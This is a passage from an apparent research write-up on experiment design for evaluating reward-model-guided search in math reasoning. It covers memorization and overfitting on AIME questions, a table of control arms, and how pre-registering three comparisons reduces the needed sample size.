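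Overlap in the generator's training data has a less predictable effect. If the generator has memorized an answer, nearly all its candidates agree and a selection rule can add little. If it has only partly memorized the answer, a few candidates will state it after poor reasoning, and a scorer that selects them will wrongly appear to be good at judging reasoning.

The simplest check is to test on newer questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that one method of further training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, while its score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. They attribute such patterns to overfitting, which can come from tuning on a familiar test as well as from training on it. A search method tuned on AIME 2024 could likewise show gains that don't carry over to newer questions. Experimenters could also give a reward model only the question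 and each candidate's final answer. If it still scores the correct answer highest, it either has memorized the answer or can solve the problem itself, and testing it on questions written after its training would distinguish the two.

### The arms a convincing attribution needs

To attribute a gain to search, to the reward model's judgment or to its biases, a study needs at least these arms, all with the same generator, prompt and questions.

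| Arm | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| One sample, averaged over many runs | Sets the starting accuracy at the temperature the search uses |
| Random pick among finished answers | Measures the gain from dropping unfinished or badly formatted answers |
| Majority vote at the full cost of the search | Measures what agreement achieves with no reward model |
| Best-of-N and weighted vote at the same cost | Measure what the reward model adds through final selection alone |
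| Best-of-N by length or another surface feature | Tests whether a simple preference could produce the same gain |
| Search with random step choices | Separates the effect of guidance from the effect of branching |
| Search guided by the reward model | Measures guidance, by comparison with the random version |
| Oracle selection from each set of candidates | Distinguishes failing to produce a right answer from failing to choose it |

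Researchers should test both searches with two ways of selecting the final answer, a plain vote and the reward model's choice, because the value of guidance depends on which is used. Human reviewers should also compare the reasoning in some selected solutions with the reasoning in random candidates that reach the same answers, without knowing which solutions were selected.

This is less work than it looks. One large pool of independent answers supplies the first five arms, as in Mirzaei's study, and only the two searches need new text from the generator. Most of the arms only help interpret the result, so the study can name three main comparisons in advance: best-of-N against a random pick, guided against random search, and the full system against a weighted vote with equal compute. Correcting for three comparisons instead of 36 reduces the number of questions needed in the 2-point example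 from about 4,100 to about 2,600.
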